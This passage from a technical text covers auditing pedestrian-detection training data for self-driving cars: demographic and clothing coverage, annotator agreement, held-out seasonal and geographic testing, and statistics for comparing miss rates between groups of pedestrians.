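Recording dates show when people might have worn shorts, but someone has to look at the images to see whether they did. Fernández Llorca and colleagues did the largest manual count among the works discussed here. Five annotators labelled more than 90,000 people from KITTI, CityPersons (which adds person boxes to Cityscapes), EuroCity Persons, BDD100K, nuImages and Tsinghua-Daimler, a dataset of mostly cyclists in Beijing. They recorded each person's age group, sex, skin tone and means of transport, and whether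 the person was in a group. They also recorded the type and colour of more than 50,000 vehicles.

Over 90% of the people in every dataset were adults. Children made up 2.71% in KITTI, 0.32% in Tsinghua-Daimler, and about 1% overall. Wheelchair users made up at most 0.09% of the people in any dataset. At these rates, the planned samples would contain roughly 60 wheelchair users among 90,000 people. Annotators marked 18% of people in nuImages and 12% in BDD100K as having dark skin, but only 0.7% to 3% in the other four datasets.

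The annotators sorted vehicles into eight colour categories but didn't record people's clothing or the season. The season shows up only indirectly. In Tsinghua-Daimler, the annotators couldn't determine the skin tone of 48% of people, which Fernández Llorca and colleagues attribute to riders wearing many clothes in cold weather. If that is right, the dataset has a seasonal gap, which a count of bare arms and legs would have shown directly.

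The results describe only people who appear fairly large in the image. The annotators needed boxes of at least 6,000 pixels to judge the attributes, and only about a fifth of the 507,049 person boxes were that big. In BDD100K, the share was about a tenth. An audit of clothing would have the same limit, so it could reveal little about distant pedestrians.

All five annotators also labelled a shared sample of 5,400 people, which allowed the researchers to measure how often they agreed. On age, the average agreement was 94.69%. This sounds excellent, but most people are obviously adults, and annotators who guessed in the same proportions would have agreed 90.90% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure, expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of what was possible:

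$$\kappa = \frac{0.9469-0.9090}{1-0.9090} \approx 0.42.$$

A kappa of 1 means that annotators agree perfectly. A high but imperfect rate of agreement can hide disagreement about rare values. For example, annotators labelling lower clothing in winter footage could agree on 99% of people because nearly everyone wears long trousers, yet disagree about most of the few who might not. Agreement on the rare value therefore needs a separate check.

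### Automatic tags and their errors

Human labels are expensive, so a team may want to tag the data with a vision-language model instead. A program crops each person from the image, and the model classifies whether the person's legs are bare. The model will make mistakes, which matter most when the attribute is rare.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pedestrians, 50 of whom wear shorts, and a team uses a model to count them. The model correctly tags 45 of the 50 (90%) and wrongly tags 199 of the other 9,950 (2%). The team would conclude that 2.4% of the pedestrians wear shorts, when the true figure is 0.5%.

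If the team knows both error rates, it can correct the estimate. Let $q$ be the tagged share, $s$ the share of true cases that the model finds, and $f$ the share of other people it tags wrongly. The true share is then

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f} = \frac{0.0244-0.02}{0.90-0.02} = 0.005.$$

But the correction is very sensitive to errors in $f$. If the team had measured $f$ as 2.5% instead of 2%, the formula would give a negative number of people in shorts. It is safer to have a person check all 244 tagged crops, which takes minutes, and a random sample of the untagged crops to estimate how many the model missed.

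The errors may also vary with the season. Yang and colleagues found that models infer rain from an umbrella, and models might just as easily infer shorts from sunshine. They would then report plenty of shorts in summer footage and miss them in autumn. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe an earlier collection of nearly a million face images whose attributes were labeled by automatic tools, which carried over the biases of their own training data. If the crops come from boxes supplied by the detector under test, the count also leaves out the people that detector misses.

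### Cross-tabulating the counts

Once people or models have labelled the attributes, engineers can tabulate them against each other. An invented example shows why the totals aren't enough. Of 10,000 pedestrians, 300 wear yellow tops and 500 are at roadworks:

| | At roadworks | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow top | 288 | 12 | 300 |
| Other colour | 212 | 9,488 | 9,700 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

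If clothing and location were unrelated, about 15 of the 300 people in yellow would be at roadworks (300 × 500 / 10,000), but 288 are. Both totals look adequate and every combination of clothing and location occurs, so the data would pass a check for pairwise coverage. Yet the detector would train on only 12 people in yellow away from roadworks. It could learn to recognise yellow clothing only near cones and barriers, and then miss a jogger in a yellow jacket.

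Engineers can run the same comparison for every pair on the list and sort the results by how far each count is from the expected count. Some strong associations, such as parkas with snow, exist in the real world. They still matter if the system will encounter exceptions, like somebody in shorts on an unusually warm February day. If an association comes only from the recording schedule, more driving at other times or places can remove it.

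### What safety standards require of the data

ISO 21448, the international standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise even when every part of a vehicle works as designed. As Madala and Do explain, it sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers should find the unknown hazardous scenarios and make the known ones safe. If a detector trained on winter data has trouble detecting people in shorts, that starts out as an unknown hazard. Listing the attribute makes the hazard known, and more data may then make it safe. Abrecht and colleagues add that clause 11 requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and that clause 13 requires monitoring once the vehicles are on the road.

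The American standard UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. It also recommends feedback loops to track unknowns. In Madala and Do's reading, both standards focus on showing that unknowns are rare and that the company has a way to learn from them.

Abrecht and colleagues say that ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification for AI in road vehicles, drew on the idea of "safety concerns", the underlying sources of a neural network's weaknesses. Their own list of fourteen includes insufficient coverage of the operational design domain. They point out that a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much as a common one with mild consequences, so a dataset that mirrors everyday traffic may not be right for training.

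General principles like these are not enough to accept or reject a dataset. Gauerhof and colleagues tried to set more specific requirements for their crossing. They assumed that the car must stop comfortably from 60 km/h, which takes about 50 metres, so the detector must find pedestrians at that distance and the data must include pedestrians that far away. They derived fourteen data requirements in this way and grouped them under relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.

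JAAD failed many of the requirements. Its data comes from North America and Eastern Europe, so it has no pelican crossings, a British type with pedestrian-operated signals. It includes some snow and rain but no fog, and none of the pedestrians are running. Most of them are much closer than 50 metres. The researchers were satisfied with the resolution and position of the cameras but could not confirm that the labels were accurate. They concluded that the dataset is not sufficient for their purpose, though it is still useful for exploring what the requirements should be.

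How strict a requirement is depends on its wording. The box-size requirement is easy to check because a box may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that contains the whole pedestrian. The requirements on people and weather call for a "sufficient range", which a company could interpret loosely. A stricter version might require 500 different people in shorts, recorded on at least 20 days in at least 10 neighbourhoods. Those figures are invented, and a team would have to justify its own by measuring how the miss rate falls as it adds examples.

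The balance requirement calls for comparable representation of every relevant class and feature, but no dataset can have equal numbers of all 1,728 combinations. Abrecht and colleagues describe a compromise in which engineers deliberately over-represent severe cases in training. If engineers do the same in the test set, they have to reweight the results to estimate how often the detector will fail in ordinary traffic.

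### Directing a limited budget towards known risks

A team that can't inspect everything has to choose where to look. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, proposes a procedure called Risk-Informed Slice Coverage. Engineers first turn safety worries into named subsets of the data, or slices, such as night scenes. They give each slice a weight that rises with the severity of a miss, how often the condition occurs, how hard it makes detection, and how likely good average results are to hide it. Each image gets the score

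$$r(x) = \sum_i w_i z_i(x),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of slice $i$ and $z_i(x)$ is 1 if the image belongs to it and 0 if it doesn't. An optional extra term can account for uncertainty or poor image quality. An image with a crowd (0.08), small pedestrians (0.15) and a person near a vehicle that may hide them (0.23) scores 0.46. The team inspects the images with the highest scores and reports which slices had too few images to support a conclusion.

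Hüger tried this on 1,000 images from the Zenseact Open Dataset with YOLOv8n, a small general-purpose detector. Of the 200 highest-scoring images, 98.5% contained both a listed risk and at least one pedestrian the detector missed, compared with 34.0% of 200 randomly chosen images.

Much of that difference arises because, by definition, an image counts only if it belongs to a listed slice, and 634 of the 1,000 images belonged to none. Even if the detector missed somebody in every eligible image, a random selection would therefore reach only about 37% on average. The detector also missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random selection, so almost any image with several people would have contained a miss. The experiment shows that the ranking concentrates listed risks, as intended, but it is poor evidence that the ranking finds failures better than random inspection.

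The prototype has six slices: night, people near vehicles that may hide them, small or distant pedestrians, motion blur, glare, and dense crowds. It has none for season or clothing. Hüger asked a language model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, for candidate slices, then cut the list by hand to those that simple signals could identify. The prompt mentioned day, night and weather in German cities, but not the time of year. Season would have been easy to tag, since the prompt allowed timestamps. The procedure allows a team to add season, or to add bare legs with a tagger that can recognise them.

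Some of the tags also depend on the detector, because YOLOv8n's boxes determine whether an image is tagged as containing a small pedestrian or a crowd. If the detector misses the only person in a clear daytime picture, the image scores zero and drops to the bottom of the ranking. Hüger acknowledges that the tags may share the detector's failures and used human annotations to measure the misses, but not to choose the images. The ranking could therefore hide images in which the detector missed someone because of their clothing.

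The reporting rule is probably the most useful part. Only two of the 1,000 images were night scenes and three had glare, and ranking the images could not add more. Hüger therefore states that the results provide little evidence about either condition. A company that applied the same rule to seasons would have to report, for example, that its test set contained four people in shorts.

### Why no list is complete

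The rule covers only conditions that someone has listed, and Abrecht and colleagues argue that no list can ever be complete. Engineers can describe a junction by its lanes, signs and road users, then add lighting, weather, colours and textures, but the possibilities become practically infinite long before the description reaches individual pixels. The world also changes after the list is finished. Madala and Do similarly point out that engineers cannot know every condition in every place.

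But a list can cover much of what engineers know and fail to think about. Madala and Do call these "unknown knowns" and distinguish them from things nobody on the team has encountered, such as a pedestrian in a reflective costume. Every engineer knows that people wear shorts in summer, but a team recording from November to March can overlook this, and a list can remind them. A gap in the list or the data is a reason to test, not proof of a failure, because a detector may handle an unlisted costume well.

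Broad entries such as season and place also bring in details that nobody thought to list. Abrecht and colleagues see this as the main use of an operational design domain in data collection. It guides where and when to record, and real roads supply the unlisted details, which a test track or simulator would not. A team that lists "July" and records on real roads that month will capture people in shorts, along with the ice cream trucks, paddling pools and sun hats it forgot to list.

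## Testing on seasons and places left out of training

If an audit finds almost nobody in shorts in the training data, engineers still have to test whether the detector misses such people in July. They can keep a whole season out of training and validation and use it only for testing. How they divide the recordings determines what the test measures.

### How random splitting leaks

A car waiting at a red light films the same pedestrian against the same wall in hundreds of nearly identical frames. If each frame is randomly assigned, with an 80% chance of going to training and a 20% chance of going to testing, the chance that at least one of a test frame's two immediate neighbours lands in the training set is $1-0.2^2$, or 96%. This causes leakage, meaning that the detector has trained on a labelled near-copy of almost every test image and can score well by memorising particular people and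 walls.

The simplest precaution is to keep all frames of a video clip in the same data split, as *Verifying Machine Unlearning with Explainable AI* (2024) does with thermal-camera footage from 188 days. But the paper also spreads the clips evenly over time, so every season appears in both training and test data. The test therefore measures performance fairly in seasons the model has trained on, but gives no information about other seasons.

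For *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017), Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center filmed people in orchards from a tractor and a pickup truck. They put all the videos of one person in one outfit into the same set, so no detector was tested on a person wearing the same outfit as in training. They also aimed for varied dress within each set. The test therefore measures how well a detector handles new outfits, but probably not how well it handles a kind of clothing missing from the training data.

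The right unit depends on the question:

| Kept whole when splitting | What training and test sets can still share | What the test score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random frames) | The same person a fraction of a second apart | Mostly memory of the recorded scenes |
| Drives | Streets, parked cars, season | Another drive on known streets in a known season |
| Neighbourhoods or cities | Season, cameras | New streets in a known season |
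| Seasons | Streets, cameras | Known streets in a new season |
| Seasons and places | Cameras | New streets in a new season |

To split the data by place, engineers can use GPS positions to draw boundaries on a map and discard the footage near each boundary, so that the same building doesn't appear in both the training and test data. They also need to keep the held-out data out of the validation set. If a team trains 20 versions of a detector and keeps the one with the best July score, July no longer counts as held out.

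Drives also matter when engineers work out how precise a result is. Pedestrians filmed on one drive share the weather, the light and the street, so their misses tend to occur together. If each drive contributes $m$ pedestrians and $\rho$ is the correlation between misses on the same drive, $n$ pedestrians are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 2,000 pedestrians from ten drives and a correlation of 0.05, the effective number is about 183. A measured miss rate of 10% then has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, rather than the 0.7 points that 2,000 independent pedestrians would give. Ten more drives would help far more than ten thousand more frames from the same ones.

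### A design that isolates season

To measure the effect of training a detector only on January images, engineers need to compare it in July with a detector trained on July images. The drop in the first detector's score between January and July isn't enough, because July may be harder for any detector, for example if leaves hide more people.

They would drive the same car with the same cameras along the same route in cold and warm months, at the same hours and on several days each. They would label equal numbers of images and pedestrians from both seasons, then train one detector on each with identical settings. Finally, they would test both detectors on separate drives from both seasons. Let $A_{WS}$ be the score of the winter-trained detector on the summer test, and name the other three scores in the same way. The average cost of training in the wrong season is

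$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A_{WW}-A_{SW})+(A_{SS}-A_{WS})\right].$$

Each pair of round brackets compares two detectors on the same test images. If summer images are harder for both detectors by the same amount, that amount cancels. Any general advantage that one training set has on both tests also cancels. These effects cancel exactly only if they are additive, so the training sets should still be the same size.

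This design removes differences in place and equipment, but several things still change together between January and July. People wear less and trees grow leaves. In Boston, the midday sun is about 24° above the horizon in late December and 71° in late June, so a 1.7-metre-tall person's shadow shrinks from 3.8 metres to 0.6. A warmer camera sensor also produces more electronic noise. Measuring the effect of clothing alone requires a test that changes only the clothes.

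### Four seasons on one route in Michigan

Michigan State University's four-season dataset comes close to this design. In *MSU-4S*, Kent, Alyaqoub and colleagues describe driving a Chevrolet Bolt with three forward-facing cameras, two lidars and six radars around an 11.2-kilometre loop in all four seasons, with occasional detours. The loop, which the MSU College of Engineering says is in East Lansing, takes in woods, a busy main road, a crowded central area and an industrial district.

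The researchers trained the camera detector YOLOv5 separately on four parts of the footage and tested each version on all four. They report the off-season results as changes in mean average precision. Their discussion treats a change as a drop from the detector's score in its own season, which implies these scores out of 100:

| Trained on | Rainy spring | Clear summer | Clear autumn | Snowy winter |
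|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy spring | 40.2 | 29.1 | 26.9 | 29.8 |
| Clear summer | 34.7 | 40.3 | 31.1 | 26.9 |
| Clear autumn | 33.2 | 32.1 | 39.4 | 32.6 |
| Snowy winter | 37.9 | 32.0 | 28.0 | 47.3 |

Every detector did best in its own season. The winter detector's score fell by 15.3 points in summer, but that left it only 8.3 points below the summer detector, which scored 40.3 on the same images. On snowy footage, the summer detector scored 20.4 points below the winter one. On average, training in the wrong one of these two seasons lowered the score by about 14 points. Averaging each detector's own drop between seasons gives the same figure.

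Comparing summer with autumn is more informative than a comparison involving snow, which changes images in ways unrelated to clothes or leaves. Kent and colleagues note that weather and lighting were similar in the two seasons, yet training on one and testing on the other lowered the score by about 8 points, or a fifth. Coloured foliage could explain the drop, but clothing had presumably changed too, and a university town has a different mix of people and traffic during term.

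The scores also average over every labelled class, including several types of road sign and vehicle, and the paper gives no separate result for pedestrians. It doesn't give the size of each training set either. The amounts of footage may have differed a lot, since an automatic count across the whole dataset found 133,387 pedestrians in clear weather, 43,081 in snow and 7,243 in rain. The paper also doesn't establish that the training and test images for a single season came from separate drives. If they shared drives, leakage would have raised the scores on the season used for training and exaggerated every drop from them.

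A lidar detector for vehicles scored 68.0 in clear weather when trained in clear weather, and 12.5 points lower in snow. When trained in snow, it scored 68.2 in snow and only 3.9 points lower in clear weather. Kent and colleagues suggest that training in difficult conditions makes a detector more robust in easier ones. If so, a team with time for one more month of lidar recording might do better to choose a snowy month, though this result is for detecting vehicles, not people.

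### A thermal camera that watched one harbour

Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues, in *Seasons in Drift*, removed differences in route altogether. In a study presented in 2021, they used a fixed thermal camera, which records infrared radiation instead of visible light, above the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark. They kept two minutes of video from every half hour, collected over eight months. They then trained two person detectors on 100 frames from February and tested them on 100 frames each from January, April and August. In a further experiment, they added 100 frames from a week in March to the training set. The mean average precision, as a percentage, was:

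| Detector | Training data | January | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | February | 79.3 | 48.6 | 48.3 |
| YOLOv5 | February and March | 86.9 | 66.4 | 61.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | February | 64.0 | 25.6 | 31.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | February and March | 69.9 | 39.1 | 33.8 |

Testing only in January would not have revealed the drop in performance. Performance was about as poor in April as in August, although the average temperature was 4.5°C in the April footage and 16.9°C in the August footage. People rarely wear summer clothing at 4.5°C, so it is a poor explanation for the April result.

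The March frames helped, but they also doubled the training set. YOLOv5 gained 7.6 points in January, where it had no seasonal gap to close, and 17.8 in April. Perhaps 10 points of the April gain therefore came from seeing a different time of year, and the rest from having more examples. Nikolov and colleagues conclude that sampling from a whole month gave better models than sampling from a single day, but their detector results show the opposite. YOLOv5 scored 52.4% in August after training on 100 frames from one February day, against 48.3% after training on 100 frames from the whole month. With only 100 test frames, a difference in either direction could be due to chance.

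The researchers then compared the scores for individual frames with weather records. For the two detectors, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.35 with temperature, and 0.26 and 0.46 with humidity. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line relationship accounts for between 7% and 21% of the variation. The paper also describes the relationship as causal, based on Granger tests, which check whether past values of one series help predict another. For the detectors, even the evidence of prediction is weak, because temperature passed only one of its six tests.

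Johansen, Jacques Junior and colleagues (2023) extended the experiment to more footage and more months in a competition, *ChaLearn LAP Seasons in Drift Challenge*. Teams trained on February footage and were scored on eight other months. The scores are lower than in the earlier experiment because the competition used a stricter measure that also rewards precisely placed boxes. The organizers' own YOLOv5 detector, trained on all of February, fell from 30.7% in January to 14.4% in July. The winning team's score fell from 41.4% to 25.7% over the same months, then rose to 47.8% in September, higher than in January.

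September can hardly resemble February more than January does, so the September test images were probably easier, at least for that team's method. Since nobody trained a detector on September or July, we can't tell from the competition whether a low score in a given month came from unfamiliar conditions or from harder images. The teams could also try out versions of their detectors on validation footage from the same eight months before the final test, so those months were not wholly unseen.

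Johansen and colleagues concluded that variety in the training data matters much more than its amount, partly because the second-placed team found that a month of footage gave no better results than a week. But both samples came from the same February, so the extra weeks added little variety. The finding is consistent with the earlier argument that labelling more winter footage doesn't close a summer gap, but it doesn't test that argument directly.

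All of these results predate 2025, and detectors have improved since. More recent work uses the same harbour camera to study the same question. *LTDv2* (2025) enlarged the dataset to more than a million frames and almost seven million labels over nine months. Johansen, Parola and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection Challenge*, reviewed a new competition with 14 finalist teams and still found failures that depended on the month. Zaben and Islam (2026), in *Seasonally Robust Thermal Object Detection*, adapted a newer detector, YOLOv11m, to the same problem.

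The sizes of these drops don't apply to a car's ordinary cameras. In a thermal image, a person can be brighter than the cold ground in February and darker than the warm ground in summer, and visible light has no close equivalent to this reversal. The thermal camera was also fixed in place, looking down on small, distant figures. Scoring each month separately is still a useful test for car cameras, but testing on a month next to the training month may not reveal a problem.

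### Pedestrian detectors on other people's streets

Researchers have done more to test new places than new seasons. Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Pedestrian Detection*, trained detectors on one public dataset and tested them on another, without any further adjustment. Their measure is an average miss rate over settings that allow between one false positive per hundred images and one per image. They counted pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. A general-purpose detector, Cascade R-CNN, had these miss rates:

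| Trained on | Caltech (Los Angeles) | CityPersons (mostly Germany) | EuroCity Persons (12 countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 6.2% | 36.5% | – |
| CityPersons | 8.8% | 11.2% | 17.4% |
| EuroCity Persons | 8.1% | 10.9% | 6.9% |
| Wider Pedestrian | 3.2% | 16.0% | 16.1% |
| Wider Pedestrian, then EuroCity Persons | 2.5% | 9.7% | – |

The detector trained on the Caltech images from Los Angeles missed more than three times as many people on the CityPersons streets as one trained on CityPersons. Place alone doesn't explain the gap, because the two datasets also differ in their cameras, their crowds and how many different people they show. Hasan and colleagues count 1,273 different people in the Caltech images and 19,238 in CityPersons. The Caltech images average less than one person each.

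A detector trained on the more varied EuroCity Persons missed slightly fewer people in CityPersons than one trained on CityPersons itself. A detector trained on Wider Pedestrian, a large collection of street and surveillance images, did very well on Caltech but worse on the European datasets. The best results came from training on Wider Pedestrian first and then on EuroCity Persons. This suggests that pretraining helps with new streets, provided that the driving data used afterwards are also varied.

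The tests also show how ordinary validation can lead a team to choose the wrong detector. When both were trained on CityPersons, a specialised pedestrian detector called BGCNet missed 8.8% of people in that dataset and Cascade R-CNN missed 11.2%. Tested on Caltech, BGCNet missed 10.2% and Cascade R-CNN 8.8%. Hasan and colleagues blame designs tuned too closely to one benchmark, as *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) had already done. A more modern network wasn't reliably better. Using a Swin Transformer as Cascade R-CNN's image-processing core lowered the share of people missed to 9.2% when the detector was trained and tested on CityPersons, but raised it to 41.9% when the detector was trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons.

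These experiments are several years old and provide little evidence about the effect of season. The 2022 paper includes pictures of the detector finding people in raincoats in the Netherlands, people in the Italian summer and people in German snow, but illustrative pictures don't give a miss rate. The CityPersons detector's higher miss rate on EuroCity Persons may be partly due to winter, which its training data lacked, but the study didn't divide the results by month, so there is no way to tell.

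### What leaves, branches and grass change

Vegetation also affects segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. A tree in leaf is a solid green region, while a bare one has sky or brick showing between thin branches. Annotators have to decide whether those gaps belong to the tree. If they label the gaps differently in winter, the segmentation score will fall even when the network has made no new mistake.

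Many lidar pulses that bounce off the outer leaves of a hedge in summer pass through it in winter and return from whatever is behind. The hedge then has a different shape in the data, and a person behind it may appear or disappear. Localisation, which means working out where the vehicle is, often compares current readings with a stored map. A map made in January may include house fronts that leaves hide in July. Kent and colleagues mention 4Seasons, a separate dataset built to test localisation across the year. Their own experiments measure only object detection, as do the thermal and cross-dataset tests, so these effects on segmentation and localisation are inferred from how the methods work, not measured by comparing data with leaves on and off.

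Plants can also look like obstacles. Pezzementi and colleagues point out that lidar alone can't distinguish people from some plants that a tractor should drive over. An orchard machine that stops for every branch or clump of weeds can't do its job, but one that ignores them all may run over a worker lying in the grass.

The orchard researchers compared detectors at false-positive rates from one in ten images to one in a thousand. Their camera took 7.5 images a second, so even the lowest rate means a false alarm about every two minutes, unless later software filters it out. To measure false positives on plants alone, they included 19,262 images without people. The wooded part of the Michigan route could be used to test car detectors in the same way, because it contains few other objects.

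The orchard data are particularly useful for studying people partly hidden by plants. They contain 76,662 labelled images of 11 people in a Florida orange grove and a Pennsylvania apple orchard. The people stand, crouch, walk and climb ladders, and a mannequin replaces them for falling and lying on the ground. Branches hide people from the side and weeds from below. People are partly hidden more often in the orange grove, because its foliage is thicker and reaches the ground, and tall weeds fill its drainage channels.

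Pezzementi and colleagues labelled only the visible part of each person and recorded whether it was more than 70%, between 30% and 70%, or less than 30% of the body. They left people who were less than 30% visible out of the main test because human annotators often couldn't identify them without seeing the neighbouring frames. Detectors that had done well on city streets didn't transfer directly to the orchards.

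The researchers observe that people often stand out in an orchard by colour, since the background is mostly green and brown. This contrast makes people easier to detect, but a model may come to rely on it, the same kind of shortcut as in Koopman's bush example. The researchers also warn that the loss of leaves can change the scene's colours and textures and which people are hidden. They did not set out to study this, and the dataset is poorly suited to it because orange trees are evergreen and the apple images come from a single collection lasting several days.

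Summer leaves can make a detector miss more pedestrians by hiding them, even if the detector hasn't learned a shortcut. In tests by Hasan and colleagues, Cascade R-CNN missed about 11% of CityPersons pedestrians who were mostly visible and 37% of those who were between 20% and 65% visible. If leaves moved one pedestrian in ten from the first group to the second, the overall miss rate would rise by roughly 2.6 percentage points. A detector trained in summer would face the same difficulty. Engineers can check for this effect by comparing summer and winter miss rates among people who are equally visible.

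### Reading a seasonal change in the score

If a detector scores lower on a held-out season than one trained on footage from that season, its ordinary test score was a poor guide to that part of the year, and something in the missing footage would have helped. The drop doesn't identify which cue the detector learned to rely on. For example, a detector that relies on trousers and one that relies on bare trees could get the same July score.

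Comparing days that differ in only some seasonal conditions can narrow down the possible causes. A hot day and a cool day in the same week of June have nearly the same foliage and sun angle, but people dress differently. If the detector misses more people on the hot day, clothing becomes a more likely cause, though heat also affects the sensor and may change who is out walking. Evergreens look much the same all year, so if detection drops as much on streets lined with them as on streets with deciduous trees, that is evidence against leaves as the main cause.

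An unchanged score is no proof of safety either. Suppose that a winter-trained detector misses 5% of pedestrians in winter. In summer, better light lowers its miss rate on people in long trousers to 3%, but it misses 43% of people in shorts, who make up one pedestrian in twenty. The overall summer miss rate is

$$0.95\times 3\% + 0.05\times 43\% = 5\%.$$

The seasonal test would register no change at all, and only a separate count for people in shorts would expose the failure.

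## Comparing miss rates between groups of pedestrians

Suppose a validation set contains 20,000 pedestrians, 100 of whom have bare legs. The detector misses 40 of those 100 people and 995 of the other 19,900, so its miss rate is 40% for people with bare legs and 5% for everyone else. Overall, it misses 1,035 people, or 5.175%. In a summer when 40% of pedestrians have bare legs, the same detector would miss 19% of all pedestrians (0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 5%).

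The overall miss rate of about 5.2% gives an engineer no reason to look further. It would have been 5% if bare legs made no difference, and a measurement on 20,000 people has a standard error of about 0.15 percentage points. Looking through the missed pedestrians might not help, because only 40 of the 1,035 have bare legs and a random sample of 50 would contain about two of them. The failure becomes obvious only when somebody labels which pedestrians have bare legs and calculates a miss rate for each group.

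This kind of comparison works for misses but not for false positives, because a false positive has no person in the box, and so no clothing, age or pose to group it by.

### How many people a group needs

A miss rate measured on a small group can be far from the true one. Engineers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. Wilson's version works well for small groups. For $n$ people, a measured miss rate $\hat p$ and $z = 1.96$, its limits are

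$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 40 misses in 100, the interval runs from about 31% to 50%, so the exact rate is uncertain but clearly far above 5%. For 4 misses in 10, the measured rate is also 40%, but the interval runs from about 17% to 69%.

A group with no misses needs a different calculation. If the true miss rate is $m$, the chance of detecting all $n$ people is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $m$ gives an upper bound of $1-0.05^{1/n}$, which is roughly $3/n$ for large groups. If the detector finds all 300 people in a group, its true miss rate is probably below about 1%. If it finds all the people in shorts but the test set has only four, the upper bound is 53%.

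A team can use the same kind of arithmetic to plan how many people to record. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a group's true miss rate is 10% rather than 5%, the team needs about 185 people from that group.

All these figures assume each person is an independent case. If the 100 boxes with bare legs show only ten people, each in ten frames, and the correlation between misses of the same person is 0.5, the earlier formula for correlated misses gives an effective sample size of about 18. The interval for a 40% miss rate then widens to about 21–62%.

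### Comparing many groups at once

Engineers usually compare a group with everyone else by calculating a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true miss rates were the same. By convention, they call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05. This convention is unreliable when they test many groups. The earlier list of clothing, colour, pose, season and light produced 208 pairs of values, such as shorts with summer. If the detector did equally well on all 208, about ten would still have p-values below 0.05 by chance.

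A small group can show a high miss rate by chance. If each of the 208 groups contained ten people and had a true miss rate of 5%, about two groups would show a miss rate of 30% or more.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons. Against a known miss rate of 5%, 4 misses in 10 have a p-value of about 0.001. This is below the corrected threshold for 20 comparisons (0.0025) but above the one for 208 (0.00024). The p-value for the 40 misses in 100 is far below both.

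Bonferroni's correction guards against even one false alarm, so it can overlook real failures in small groups. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. Engineers sort the $k$ p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one, in position $i$, that satisfies

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{k}\times 0.05.$$

They then flag that group and all those before it. Suppose five groups have p-values of 0.0001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so they flag the first three groups. They would flag one group with Bonferroni's correction and four with no correction.

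Overlooking a group may lead to deaths, whereas a false alarm may only add a few days of labelling. It therefore makes sense to screen groups with the more lenient procedure first, then test the flagged ones again on fresh data. The highest miss rate among many groups is partly due to chance, so that group's rate will usually be lower in the second test even if the failure is real. Fresh data matter even more if a program searches through thousands of possible groups.

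### Separating clothing from distance, occlusion and light

A large, statistically secure gap may still have nothing to do with clothing. Suppose a company recorded most of its summer footage on a wide seafront road, where pedestrians are far from the car. In this invented example, people with bare legs appear smaller in the image, and the detector misses more small figures whatever they are wearing:

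| Height in the image | Bare legs: missed | Long trousers: missed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 80 pixels | 48 of 150 (32%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| 80 pixels or more | 3 of 50 (6%) | 60 of 1,500 (4%) |
| All | 51 of 200 (25.5%) | 210 of 2,000 (10.5%) |

The overall gap is 15 percentage points, but only 2 among people of similar height in the image. Distance is a confounder, a second property that varies with clothing and explains most of the gap. If the people in trousers had the same mix of heights as the people with bare legs, the detector would miss 23.5% of them (0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 4%).

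Occlusion and brightness matter as well as height, but splitting the data by all three soon leaves too few people in each subset. Engineers can instead match each person with bare legs to a person in long trousers whose box height is within, say, 10% of theirs, with about the same share of the body visible and similar brightness, preferably from the same drive. They should use the annotators' boxes for matching, not the detector's.

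Suppose they find a match for each of the 100 people with bare legs in the first example. The detector misses both people in 10 pairs, only the one with bare legs in 30, only the one in trousers in 6, and neither in 54. It therefore misses 40% of the people with bare legs and 16% of their matches. The gap is 24 points, down from 35 before matching, so the matched conditions account for 11 points of the original gap. If clothing made no difference, the 36 pairs with one miss should split about evenly. A split as uneven as 30 to 6 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 trials.

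Matching discards everyone without a partner. Regression can use the whole dataset, by fitting a formula for each person's miss rate $m$:

$$\ln\frac{m}{1-m} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 B + \beta_2 \ln h + \beta_3 v + \beta_4 L.$$

Here $B$ is 1 for bare legs and 0 otherwise, $h$ is the box height, $v$ is the visible share of the body, and $L$ is the brightness. The odds ratio $e^{\beta_1}$ is the factor by which bare legs multiply the odds of a miss when the other properties stay the same. Without the other terms, the first example has an odds ratio of 12.7, because the odds rise from 5/95 to 40/60. If adding those terms lowered the ratio to 5, bare legs would raise a 5% miss rate to about 21%.

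Regression depends on the data including comparable people. If everyone with bare legs was filmed in bright sun and everyone in trousers under cloud, the formula still produces an estimate, but it relies on an assumption about how brightness affects detection. Neither method can correct for a confounder that nobody measured.

Engineers can also control for too much. If a detector misses bare legs because skin blends in with a pale wall, adjusting for the contrast between the person and the wall removes part of the effect they are looking for. A child's bounding box is shorter than an adult's at the same distance, so adjusting for box height helps show why a detector misses children. But children are in just as much danger if their size explains the misses, so the raw gap measures the risk to a group.

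### What studies found for children and skin tone

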